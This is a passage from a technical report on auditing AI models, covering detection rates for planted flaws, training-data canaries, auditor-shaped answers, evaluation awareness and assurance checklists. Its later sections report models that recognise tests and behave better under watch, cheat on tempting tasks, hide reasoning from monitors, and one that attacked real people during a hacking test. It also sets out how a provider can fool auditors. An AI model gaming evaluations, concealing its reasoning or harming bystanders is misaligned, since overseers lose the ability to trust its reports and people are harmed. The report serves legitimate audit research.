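The detection rate for natural flaws is also uncertain. Szablewski and colleagues' oracles were about 2.5 times less successful on models that had learned by imitation. If AuditBench's best detection rate fell by the same factor for natural flaws, to about 23%, a clean audit would lower a 10% prior probability of a flaw only to 7.9%.

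Repeating an audit helps less than auditors would expect from the average detection rate. Ten independent runs would miss a flaw about 1% of the time if each had a 35.5% chance of finding it, but 52% of the time at the 1-in-16 detection rate for opposition to AI regulation. Auditors gain more by adding a method that finds different flaws.

If auditors raise no false alarms, they need a detection rate of about 91% for an audit that finds nothing to lower the probability of a flaw from 10% to 1%. They could demonstrate this rate with 95% confidence by finding the flaw in 32 out of 32 planted-flaw models. Lowering the probability from 50% to 1% would require a detection rate of about 99%, and demonstrating that would take nearly 300 models without a miss. The test models would have to be independent examples of the flaws that auditors might meet in practice, but AuditBench's 56 models share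 14 flaws and a single base model.

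## Finding out what a model was trained on with planted canaries

People who publish text can plant markers in it to find out whether developers train on it, much as researchers plant flaws in models to test auditors. The marker has to be there before a developer collects the text. For text already online without a marker, outsiders must rely on tests made after the fact, which give much weaker evidence.

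### Membership inference and its missing comparison set

Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Most methods start from the model's loss on the text, which measures how badly the model predicts each token from the ones before it:

loss = −(1/*L*) × Σ log *p*(token *i*, given the earlier tokens),

where *L* is the number of tokens. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a low loss suggests that the model has seen the text before. But models also have a low loss on clichés and legal boilerplate that they could predict anyway. The evaluator therefore needs to know what the loss would be if the model had not trained on the text.

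Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that outsiders cannot measure a test's false positive rate for a large closed model. Measuring it for a particular text would require training the model many times without that text and counting how often the test still flagged it. Outsiders lack the data and the training procedure, and the cost would be enormous. Instead, they usually run the test on other texts that the model cannot have seen and count the false alarms. This gives the right rate only if the target text was picked at random from the same group as the comparison texts.

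Many evaluators compare the articles they suspect were in the training data with articles published after that data ends. The later articles mention new people and events, so a model may predict them worse than older ones even if it trained on neither. Choosing articles from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this difference in content, but then the test covers only a few weeks of publications. The developer may also have copied the website a year before the official cutoff, in which case none of the suspected articles were in the training data.

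An author could instead test whether the published text is more predictable to a model than unpublished drafts are. Zhang, Das and colleagues object that a final version differs from a draft in quality, and that publication changes the rest of the web. To illustrate the second problem, they imagine that J. K. Rowling picked the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". The published text would still be more predictable than a version about Leo Osborne to a model trained on encyclopedia articles and fan pages, but not on the books.

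Some of these tests barely work when the training texts are chosen at random. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tried two methods on books that they had randomly included in or excluded from the training data of a model with 1.3 billion weights. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, so guessing scores 0.5. The methods scored 0.51 and 0.52, down from 0.86 and 0.88 in their original papers. Meeus and colleagues attribute the drop to their model, which was small for the amount of data and memorised little. The random assignment may also explain part of the drop, since the original papers compared texts from different periods.

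### A black-box contamination audit

Most membership inference also requires token probabilities. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, describe a method that needs only the model's output. It tests for contamination, meaning that a benchmark or other dataset was in the training data. The method relies on the idea that related text helps a model predict a new document but can interfere with one it has memorised. It has four steps:

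1. Take a document from the dataset and find the three most similar documents in the same dataset.
2. Choose up to 16 positions in the document where the preceding words also occur in the similar documents.
3. At each position, ask the model for the next token twice, once with only the document so far and once with excerpts from the similar documents placed in front.
4. Among the predictions that the excerpts changed between right and wrong, calculate the share that went from right to wrong. A high share suggests that the model trained on the dataset.

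The researchers tested 11 open-weight models whose training data is public. Their method distinguished training datasets from later or otherwise unseen ones with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.56 to 0.73 for three other black-box methods. Its AUC for single documents was 0.78. The method detected 116 of 129 training datasets and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 unseen ones, using a threshold chosen using other models.

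The method did not give a usable result on any of five frontier models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the document, and produced the right token at only about 1% of positions. On Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, datasets that Lau and colleagues expected to find in the training data scored about the same as texts from 2026. They suggest that strong models predict familiar kinds of text so well that the excerpts have few prediction errors left to correct. The method also requires the evaluator to write the start of the model's reply, which some providers no longer allow.

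A simple classifier that looked only at the texts, without querying any model, separated the training datasets from the unseen ones with an AUC of 0.72, so the two groups differed in ways unrelated to training. To remove these differences, the researchers fine-tuned 14 models on randomly chosen datasets, which gave 56 versions. Their method still achieved an AUC of 0.86. An older method, which adjusts a text's loss for how easily the text compresses, fell from 0.76 in the original comparison to 0.55, so much of its earlier success may have come from differences between the texts.

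These experiments show that the score responds to training, but they do not provide a false positive rate for a particular dataset in a closed model. Six of the nine false alarms involved the same collection of patents from 2025, which the method wrongly flagged in 6 of the 11 models even though its false positive rate across all datasets was 5%. An owner of similar patents who relied on the 5% figure could easily make a false accusation. The argument against membership inference therefore still applies to the audit, and Lau and colleagues write that black-box evidence alone cannot prove that a developer used specific data.

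Zhang, Das and colleagues allow some exceptions. One is when a model reproduces long passages word for word, which evaluators can check against a web corpus. Another is when the owner added something random to the data before publishing it.

### How to plant a canary

Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to their maps so that they could recognise copies. A canary is a similar marker for training data, except that the owner chooses it at random from many alternatives. The procedure is as follows:

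1. Generate many equivalent variants, for example 1,000 random strings of the same length.
2. Choose one of them at random.
3. Seal a dated record of all the variants, the choice and the planned test. The owner can leave the record with a notary, or publish its cryptographic hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the record.
4. Publish only the chosen variant, inside the text to be protected.
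5. When a developer releases a model, calculate its loss on every variant and rank them from lowest to highest.

Suppose the model did not train on the canary or on anything influenced by it. Its losses on the 1,000 variants would then be the same whichever one the owner had published. They form a fixed list, and the owner's random choice is equally likely to fall at any place on it. The published variant therefore has a 1 in 1,000 chance of each rank. With *N* variants,

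P(rank ≤ *k*) = *k*/*N*,

so the p-value is the rank divided by the number of variants. If the published variant ranks third out of 1,000, the p-value is 0.003. When variants tie, the owner should give the published one the worst of the tied ranks.

This calculation requires no assumptions about how the model works. The model may assign higher probability to strings that start with a 7, but the owner was no more likely to publish one of those than any other variant. Because the owner chose the published variant at random, the unpublished ones provide the comparison set that membership inference lacks.

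The canary must also have no effect on other text. If people quote a striking phrase or an invented fact, a model could learn it without training on the owner's pages. Zhang, Das and colleagues suggest that each news article include a random nine-digit identifier, which few people would have reason to repeat. The evaluator can compare the published identifier with 999 others chosen at random from the billion possible, which can give a p-value as low as 0.001.

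Researchers often report the result as exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of variants) − log₂(rank).

With 1,024 variants, a rank of 1 gives an exposure of 10, a rank of 32 gives 5, and a rank of 512 gives 1. The p-value is 2 to the power of minus the exposure, so each additional unit of exposure halves the p-value.

A canary can have an exposure above zero even if the model never trained on it. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, calculates that random guessing would produce a median exposure of 1 and an average of about 1.44, with a quarter of canaries at 2 or more. The average is higher than the median because a few canaries get very good ranks by luck. An average exposure of 1.4 across 50 canaries would therefore be no evidence that the model was trained on them.

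### Testing with text alone

Ranking variants by loss requires token probabilities, which many closed models do not provide. With text-only access, the owner can use pairs of canaries instead. Suppose the owner writes one pair for each of 20 documents and flips a coin for each pair to decide which canary to publish. After a model's release, the evaluator shows the model the sentence before each published canary, followed by both canaries from the pair in random order, and asks which one comes next.

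If the model did not train on the documents, each answer has a one-half chance of matching the coin flip. The probability of 16 or more matches is

[C(20,16) + C(20,17) + C(20,18) + C(20,19) + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ = 6,196 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.006,

where C(20,16) is the number of ways to choose 16 pairs out of 20. If the model prefers the published canary 16 times or more, that is good evidence that the canaries were in its training data. The model may prefer certain kinds of strings without affecting this probability, because a separate coin flip decided each pair. The evaluator does have to settle beforehand how to count refusals and how often to repeat each question.

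Twenty pairs are enough only if the model remembers the canaries well. A model with a 90% chance of picking the published canary in each pair has about a 96% chance of reaching 16 matches. If its chance per pair is 70%, its chance of reaching 16 is only 24%. With 100 pairs, a threshold of 63 matches would have about the same false positive rate, and the model with a 70% chance per pair would have about a 95% chance of reaching it.

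Owners can also watermark the wording of their texts, another method that needs only the model's output. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the owner uses a language model to rewrite the texts with more green words than usual. A model trained on them will then use slightly more green words too. Zhang, Das and colleagues report that researchers have detected this when as little as 5% of the training text carried the watermark, but hardly any publisher supplies that much of a frontier model's training data.

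### Length and repetition

Meeus and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how long a canary should be and how often to repeat it. They generated passages with Llama 2, inserted them into public-domain books and had the books included in the training data of CroissantLLM, a model trained on 3 trillion tokens. They compared the planted passages with similar ones they had held back. The table gives the AUC for the best of their three tests, which divided CroissantLLM's loss by Llama 2's.

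| Length of canary | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 50 tokens | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 100 tokens | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Even the best result would be weak evidence about a single book. With an AUC of 0.75, the published canary outranks about 75% of its unpublished alternatives on average, so its average p-value is about 0.25. An owner with many books could get stronger evidence. If 20 books each contained 1,000 copies of a different canary, the published canaries would outrank their unpublished twins in at least 16 of the 20 comparisons about 41% of the time. With 100 books, they would almost always reach the threshold of 63.

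In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) found much stronger signals. They first trained small models on documents that ended in a random string of characters. Adding the string to more documents lowered the model's loss on it, but going beyond 200 documents made little further difference. Longer strings made the published string stand out more clearly because averaging the loss over more tokens made the losses on the unpublished strings vary less.

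Wei and colleagues then looked for natural canaries in BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights and mostly public training data. They used hashes, which look like random strings and often appear in programmers' forum posts. They compared BLOOM's loss on hashes from its training data with its loss on new random strings of the same length, and estimated that detection was reliable once a hash occurred at least 90 times. One 128-character hash stood out by 10 standard deviations after 12 occurrences, while 32-character hashes needed more than 100 for a strong signal.

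The two papers differ less when canaries are counted per token of training data. CroissantLLM was trained on each book twice, so 1,000 copies amounted to about 0.7 per billion training tokens. Ninety copies in BLOOM's 341 billion tokens amount to about 0.3 per billion. BLOOM still showed a stronger signal with fewer copies, probably because it has over 100 times as many weights.

If detection depended only on the density of copies, an owner would need about 8,000 copies in a training set of 30 trillion tokens to match the 90 in BLOOM's. The true number may be lower. When Wei and colleagues increased the amount of training data, the signal weakened in a model with 70 million weights but hardly changed in one with 410 million. However, their largest training run used only 12 billion tokens, so their results don't show how many copies a frontier model would require.

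### Wording

Unusual text is easier to detect. Meeus and colleagues found that, for 100-token canaries with 1,000 copies, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable passages to 0.8 for the least predictable. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on several kinds of canary at once. The model memorised canaries made of rare tokens best, followed by text from a language model and then random tokens. Increasing the number of copies of a rare-token canary from 1 to 16 doubled its measured risk of leaking.

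An evaluator who sees only a model's text may do better with moderately strange canaries than with completely random ones. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 12B write canaries at high temperatures, which makes the text odd but leaves some of its structure. They then fine-tuned the same model on emails from the energy company Enron, with 3,000 canaries mixed in and another 3,000 held back. The strangest canaries, written at a temperature of 3, were the easiest to detect from the model's probabilities. But when the researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of a canary and asked for the next 10, it did best on less strange canaries, written at temperatures of 0.8 to 1.5.

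The copy counts in this experiment are a poor guide to publishing canaries on the web, because canaries would make up a far smaller share of a frontier model's training data. In the experiment, each canary appeared up to 30 times, and at 10 copies each, canaries made up 6.4% of the fine-tuning data.

*SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026) proposes five kinds of canary: rare words, invented phrases, unusual word order, distinctive claims and identifiers in code comments. The paper reports an AUC of 0.89 overall and 0.86 even if the developer paraphrases all the text. These figures come from a simulation, and Weinberg did not train a model. The simulation draws numbers from two bell curves, with the gap between them based on earlier research, so the results reflect its assumptions. Distinctive claims can also produce false positives, since other people may repeat them. An owner who uses them should still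 choose each claim at random from a sealed list.

### Visibility and placement

Repeating a strange passage a thousand times would ruin a book for readers, so owners may prefer to hide their canaries. Meeus and colleagues put one in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that Apache Nutch, the crawler behind the public web archive Common Crawl, retrieved it. A developer that keeps only the visible text would discard it. A visible canary, such as an article number, is more likely to survive this filtering but is easier for people to notice and remove.

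Wei and colleagues also tried replacing letters with Unicode characters that look identical to readers but produce different tokens. When they used a secret random key to choose which letters to replace in each word, the signal was about as strong as with a 20-character random string. The signal weakened when many owners used the same method, because the model had then seen most of the possible spellings. Random strings did not interfere with one another this way.

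Copies of a canary should go into many documents, since repeating it within a single one seems to add less. In BLOOM, two long hashes had a weak signal despite occurring many times. Wei and colleagues found that most of these occurrences were in the same document, so the hashes appeared in fewer separate training steps. Using a different canary for each section of a website would show which sections a developer used, but each canary would have fewer copies.

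The evaluator should record the text around each canary and include it in the test. In experiments by Meeus and colleagues, adding the preceding 100 tokens raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.69 for 50-token canaries with 1,000 copies, but made little difference for 100-token canaries.

### Why a model may show no trace of a canary

Developers often remove duplicates before training. Removing duplicate documents has little effect on a canary that appears in many different articles, but removing repeated passages can reduce a thousand copies to one. Meeus and colleagues thought removing repeated passages was too expensive to be common in 2024. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes how the owner can get around such removal by planting slightly different versions of a canary instead of exact copies. The evaluator then tests the original, which is always among the planted versions.

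Developers also filter out text that looks like spam or nonsense. The filters that Meeus and colleagues considered did not remove their canaries, but a developer that knew about canaries could design a filter to find them, because canaries are strange text, which is also why models memorise them easily.

A model can also forget its training data. Bordt and Pawelczyk mixed benchmark questions and their answers into their model's training data. Four copies raised the model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, while 144 copies raised it by 19 points. An owner who puts a different canary in each of a handful of articles will probably detect none of them, even if the developer trained on every article.

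The choice of test can also decide the result. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026) tracked a canary in a small Llama model as training continued on other data. The model's average loss on a 20-token sample kept rising, which suggested that it was forgetting the canary. Over the same period, its success rate at reproducing the canary in a text-generation test rose from zero to 78%. In a small Qwen model, 98% of the change in average loss came from the fixed introduction to the canary, and the loss on the random string hardly changed. Evaluators should therefore calculate the loss on the random string alone and, if possible, also plan a text-generation test.

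For these reasons, a null result does not show that a developer left the data out. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer used the data, and the test has the 24% power calculated above for 20 pairs. A null result lowers that chance only to about 43%. Owners rarely know the power of their test because it depends on how the developer cleaned the data and how much the model memorises.

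### How a canary test can produce a false accusation

The p-value is valid only if the owner chose the canary before seeing how the model responded. A dishonest owner could look for a string to which the model assigns a high probability, then claim to have picked it at random for publication. The sealed record prevents this by proving that the list and the choice existed before the model. It can also include the exact test, so the owner cannot try several and report the best one.

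The record must also stay secret. If the unpublished variants leak onto the web, the model may train on them, which would hide a real effect. If the published canary becomes known, people may discuss it elsewhere, and the model could learn it from those discussions. Even the test reveals the variants to the provider, which could use the queries to train its next model. Holding some pairs back lets the owner test that model as well.

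The evaluator also has to turn off web search, or the model may find the canary on the owner's page. To check the test itself, the evaluator can run it on a model that the same developer trained before the canary existed. If that model also seems to recognise the canary, something is wrong with the test.

Testing many models makes false alarms more likely. If an owner tests 20 models that never used the data, each at a threshold of 5%, the chance of wrongly accusing at least one developer is about 64%. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.25%. At that threshold, 16 matches out of 20 would no longer count, but 17 would, because the probability of getting at least that many by chance is about 0.13%.

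Even a valid positive result proves only that the model's training data contained the canary, not where the developer got it. It also doesn't show whether the training data included the owner's other documents, unless those contained their own canaries.

### The BIG-bench string

A secret canary is meant to show that protected text got into training data, but the best-known canary in AI was meant to keep tests out of it. That canary is part of BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Its creators put the same long identifier into the test files and asked developers to exclude any document that contained it. They published the identifier because developers can't filter out a string they don't know.

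Some developers did not exclude all the text containing the string. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4-base, the version of GPT-4 before its training as an assistant, could both reproduce it. Another tester got the correct string from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, after discarding an earlier result from Meta's own chat service because the service had searched the web.

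The string is far too long to guess, so a model that reproduces it without a web search was almost certainly trained on text containing it. This does not prove that the model trained on the BIG-bench tests, because the string also appears in forum posts about canaries, and a developer could remove the test questions but leave those posts in. A model that cannot reproduce the string may still have trained on copies of the questions that lacked it.

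There is better evidence for GPT-4. According to jmason.ie, GPT-4-base also recalled large portions of the code for several of the 19 BIG-bench tasks tested, including one on simple arithmetic. OpenAI had already acknowledged in its 2023 GPT-4 technical report that parts of BIG-bench got into the training data by accident, and that it therefore left the benchmark out of its published results.

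## Detecting answers shaped for the auditor

The tests described so far assume that an evaluator gets the same answers as everyone else. This assumption fails if a provider serves auditors a different system, or if everyone gets the same model but it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Comparing an audit account with ordinary accounts can reveal the first problem but not the second, because the model can recognise test questions on any account.

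### How a provider can pass while treating users differently

Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, study audits of software that makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to remove a post. They assume the worst case for the auditor, in which the provider sees all the audit questions at once and knows who sent them. The provider can then cheat in three steps:

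1. The auditor sends a set of cases, planning to compare the share of positive answers in two groups of people.
2. The provider computes its real answers, then changes as few as possible until the two shares match.
3. The auditor receives the changed answers, while users keep getting the real ones.

A provider can use standard methods for making a model fairer to choose which answers to change in an audit, while leaving its answers to users unchanged.

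To notice the changes, the auditor needs some idea of what answers an honest system would give, which the paper calls a prior. The paper proves that a prior is useless if the provider knows it and at least one plausible set of answers is also fair, because the provider can return that set and appear both fair and honest. A public benchmark with published answers therefore does not help the auditor detect the manipulation.

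A private set of cases with known correct answers offers some protection. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 such cases, 500 from each group. The provider's real system gets 15% of them wrong, and the auditor accepts error rates of up to 20% because honest systems for this task can be that inaccurate. The provider can then make 50 correct answers wrong without exceeding the auditor's limit. Changing 50 answers in one group moves that group's share by 10 percentage points, so the provider can hide a gap of at least that size. It can hide a larger gap if some of its changes correct mistakes.

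Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues tested this with models that predicted employment from US census data or predicted features such as smiling from celebrity photographs. The manipulated answers hid gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. As the auditor's private set grew to 5,000 cases, the gap the provider could hide shrank to zero for smiling, an easy task on which different models have similar error rates. In the other three experiments, the provider could still hide some unfairness.

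The paper also cites earlier work, including a 2020 paper by Le Merrer and Trédan, on how providers can mislead auditors by giving false explanations of their decisions. All of this research concerns systems with simple outputs. A chatbot's answers are harder to mark as right or wrong, so an auditor would probably have to tolerate more variation, which would give a dishonest provider more room to shape its answers.

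### What a second source adds

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, later revised) shows why more queries through the same channel do not help. Suppose a hiring tool accepts 50% of men and 12% of women. The ratio is 0.24, far below the 0.80 threshold in US guidelines. If the provider turns 32% of the women's rejections into acceptances for the audit, the women's rate rises to about 40% and the ratio to 0.80. An auditor who sends ten times as many queries will only measure the false 40% more precisely. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Godinot and colleagues, which found that some models are harder to audit under manipulation and that choosing questions adaptively cannot make up for this.

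The auditor therefore needs a source that the provider has not prepared for the audit, such as the public website. The two sources need not match perfectly, as long as the auditor knows how often they would disagree if the provider were honest. For example, an audit interface may record an applicant's sex while the public application form shows only a name, so the auditor has to guess sex from the name. In the paper's experiment, guesses from first names were 94.2% accurate. Among 127 cross-checked cases, an auditor would expect about seven mismatches from wrong guesses alone, and 13 or more would occur only about 3% of the time.

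The paper reports that these 127 cross-checks, out of 750 queries, had a 70% chance of detecting the manipulation when the provider changed 32% of the rejections. Its formula gives nearly 100% for the same numbers, so the principle is better established than the number of queries needed. The expected rate of mismatches must come from an independent source such as a census, because a provider that supplies the rate can overstate it to hide its changes.

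Researchers have found discrepancies by checking platforms' data against a second source. During the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers found that TikTok's official API did not match its public interface, and others found inconsistencies in Meta's advertising data. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues present these cases as evidence that manipulation is a practical threat, but a faulty API could produce the same discrepancies.

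### Comparing an audit account with ordinary accounts

Suppose an evaluator draws 2,000 prompts from one population and assigns them at random, half to the audit account and half to ordinary accounts. Graders who do not know which account produced an answer mark 20 of the audit account's answers as bad (2%) and 50 of the others (5%). The combined rate is 70 out of 2,000, or 3.5%. By the same calculation as for the FrontierMath scores, the difference in standard errors is

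*z* = (0.05 − 0.02) / √(0.035 × 0.965 × (1/1000 + 1/1000)) ≈ 0.03 / 0.0082 ≈ 3.7.

Chance alone would produce a difference this large, in either direction, about once in 4,000 comparisons. The 95% interval for the true difference is about 1.4 to 4.6 percentage points. With 200 prompts per channel, the same percentages would give a *z* of 1.6, which is inconclusive. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 2% from 3%, the evaluator would need about 3,800 prompts per channel.

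A large *z* shows that the channels differ but not that the provider is cheating. Ordinary accounts may run with different standing instructions, a cheaper version of the model or a memory of earlier conversations. The evaluator should match these settings where possible and send both sets of prompts over the same hours. If the ordinary accounts differ from one another as much as they differ from the audit account, the audit account is probably not getting special treatment. If one of ten ordinary accounts produced most of the bad answers, the 1,000 prompts were not independent and the calculation overstates the evidence.

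Finding no difference between answers to the audit accounts and the ordinary accounts is reassuring only if the provider cannot tell that the ordinary accounts also belong to the evaluator. Serving records would show more directly whether the provider treated the accounts differently. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, even limited access to a model's internals helped detect manipulated answers.

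Terms of service can get in the way of this comparison. They may forbid automated use of a chat product, multiple accounts or false registration details, all of which would make it easier to send 1,000 prompts without being recognised. An evaluator who breaks the terms risks suspension, and possibly legal action where the law does not protect testers. Asking for permission removes that risk but may tell the provider which accounts to treat well, so a general permission that does not name the accounts or dates would be better. Volunteers could also enter assigned prompts by hand in their own accounts, which is slow but uses genuine customers. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues want regulators to guarantee auditors access to public interfaces, because European rules currently focus on dedicated audit interfaces.

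### Models that recognise a test

Even if a provider is honest, its model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is probably being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published measurements of it in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96% of episodes in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

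Other reported figures are lower, but they measure different things. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own results for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs of test awareness inside the model, and in 43% of automated audit transcripts it found signs connected to a concrete choice the model made. The figure for the earlier Opus 5 was 32%. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, gave the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 a score of 60%.

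None of these percentages measures how far off a test result is. According to cheema, Anthropic provided little or no estimate of whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

Researchers can measure how much a model shapes its answers for an auditor by changing what they tell it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, the opposite of what one would expect if they were trying to impress a tester. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's correct objective and telling it an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

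A smaller experiment seems to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempted models to cheat and added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. But the line mentioned behaviour as well as testing, so it may have worked by suggesting the objective. The result is tentative and comes from a single task. Fable 5.2 did cheat on a programming problem that had exploitable flaws but wasn't designed as a trap.

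Researchers with access to a model's internals have also directly changed its awareness of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment that suppressed features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. This made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more, which suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on suspecting a test. However, the suppression could also have made the model less cautious in general.

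### Why stated awareness is an imperfect measure

Counting how often a model mentions a test can miss awareness that the model does not write down. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum post, reports that interpretability tools showed an earlier Mythos model recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour with no trace in its reasoning text. Newer models can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested before it could solve only problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

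Counting a model's statements that it is being tested can also overestimate how often it believes this. During an AISI test of hacking ability in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A statement that "this is only a test" may therefore be an excuse rather than a belief. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation.

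Models also sometimes suspect a test during real use. One participant in the forum discussion *Predicting LLM safety before release* gives the example of a tool that returns an unexpected error. The 96% figure would be easier to interpret alongside the same model's rate in real use, which outsiders rarely have. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that checking any measure of awareness against behaviour in real use requires data from that use.

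Discarding every episode in which the model mentions a test does not solve the problem, because it can leave too few episodes to estimate the failure rate precisely. If the model mentions a test in 96% of 1,000 episodes, only 40 remain. With no failures in those 40, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 7%, compared with 0.3% if there were no failures in all 1,000. The 40 are also not a random sample, and may be the episodes with the least temptation to misbehave.

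### Realistic material and reasoning text

Evaluators can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations from earlier OpenAI models, removed the last answer and had a new model write a replacement. The new model showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as it did in real use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations.

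OpenAI's conversations are private, but outsiders can do the same with WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried this on five OpenAI models with about 100,000 conversations. They used a model to check the answers for 19 kinds of bad behaviour, then compared the results with rates from OpenAI's own records. Without the models' reasoning text, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 4.0 on average. If an outsider measured 20 failures per 100,000 answers, an error of that size would mean the true rate was 5 or 80.

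This accuracy is good enough to distinguish rare failures from common ones, but not to check a claim that a rate is below 0.1% when the estimate is close to that figure. The method also works poorly for AI agents. Estimates for six kinds of failure linked to agentic work, such as lying about the use of tools, had errors about 37 times larger than estimates for the rest. Old chats contain few long tasks, and a test environment may not reproduce the tools a model uses in the real product. Even with private conversations, Williams and colleagues underestimated the rate of one tool-related failure in GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21, mainly because of such differences between the test environment and the product.

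Giving the grader access to the reasoning text reduced Sheahan and Carroll's average error only from 4.0 to 3.6. It mattered much more for concealed uncertainty, where a model hides its doubts from the user, because the error for that category was about three times larger without the reasoning text. Reasoning text can also reveal what a model thinks a test is measuring. In Hsu and Arnesen's experiment, that belief affected behaviour more than simply being told that it was a test. Reasoning text becomes less useful if models write less of it when they expect someone to read it, as OpenAI found its agents did when told that a monitor was watching.

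## Obtaining confidential disclosures and checking them

Reasoning text helps an evaluator only if training has not taught the model to leave its plans out of that text. The evaluator cannot determine this by querying the model, because a model that had learned to hide its plans could write the same harmless-looking text as a model with nothing to hide. The developer's staff may know how they trained the model, so the evaluator has to ask them, usually under a confidentiality agreement, and then decide how much of their answer to believe.

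### What to ask for

In an assurance checklist, an evaluator lists assumptions behind its evaluation for the developer to confirm or deny. The nonprofit METR introduced one for its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers had made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Readers could not judge those answers for themselves. Lucas Sato of METR explained on the forum LessWrong that METR had redacted the checklist's specific wording from the published report.

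METR printed a full list of questions in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR asked the company to confirm these assumptions, among others, and to explain each answer briefly:

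- Nobody trained the model in a way that would silently weaken the abilities under test.
- METR knew of every unusual ability or tool that mattered, and its access was good enough to match the best performance seen inside the company.
- METR saw the model's raw reasoning text. Training had not rewarded the model for making that text look acceptable, or penalised it for mentioning deception.
- Nobody had observed the model deliberately underperforming at any point in training, and the company had run monitoring that should have caught it.
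- Staff knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's abilities could be.

The question about underperformance is well designed because it also covers the company's monitoring. Without that part, a company that never looked for underperformance could truthfully say it had seen none.

METR also received documents, including the unredacted risk report, an internal Anthropic team's critical review of it, and sample data from Anthropic's tests. Its requests have since become more specific. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining a developer's internal incidents, whether its AI agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI speeds up its research.

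### Separating evidence from assertion

An evaluator's report should distinguish the facts the evaluator observed from those the developer only stated. METR did this in its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by listing its key assumptions next to OpenAI's assertions. Three of them appear below, with the records that would settle each one.

| METR's assumption | OpenAI's assertion | Ground truth |
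|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage the model to hide relevant information | There was no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning | Training code and reward records |
| METR's results fit what OpenAI's researchers know | No known evidence would directly contradict METR's core results | OpenAI's internal test results |
| The model has no unexpectedly easy chance to sabotage security | The model performs no security-critical functions without some human oversight | Access permissions and logs |

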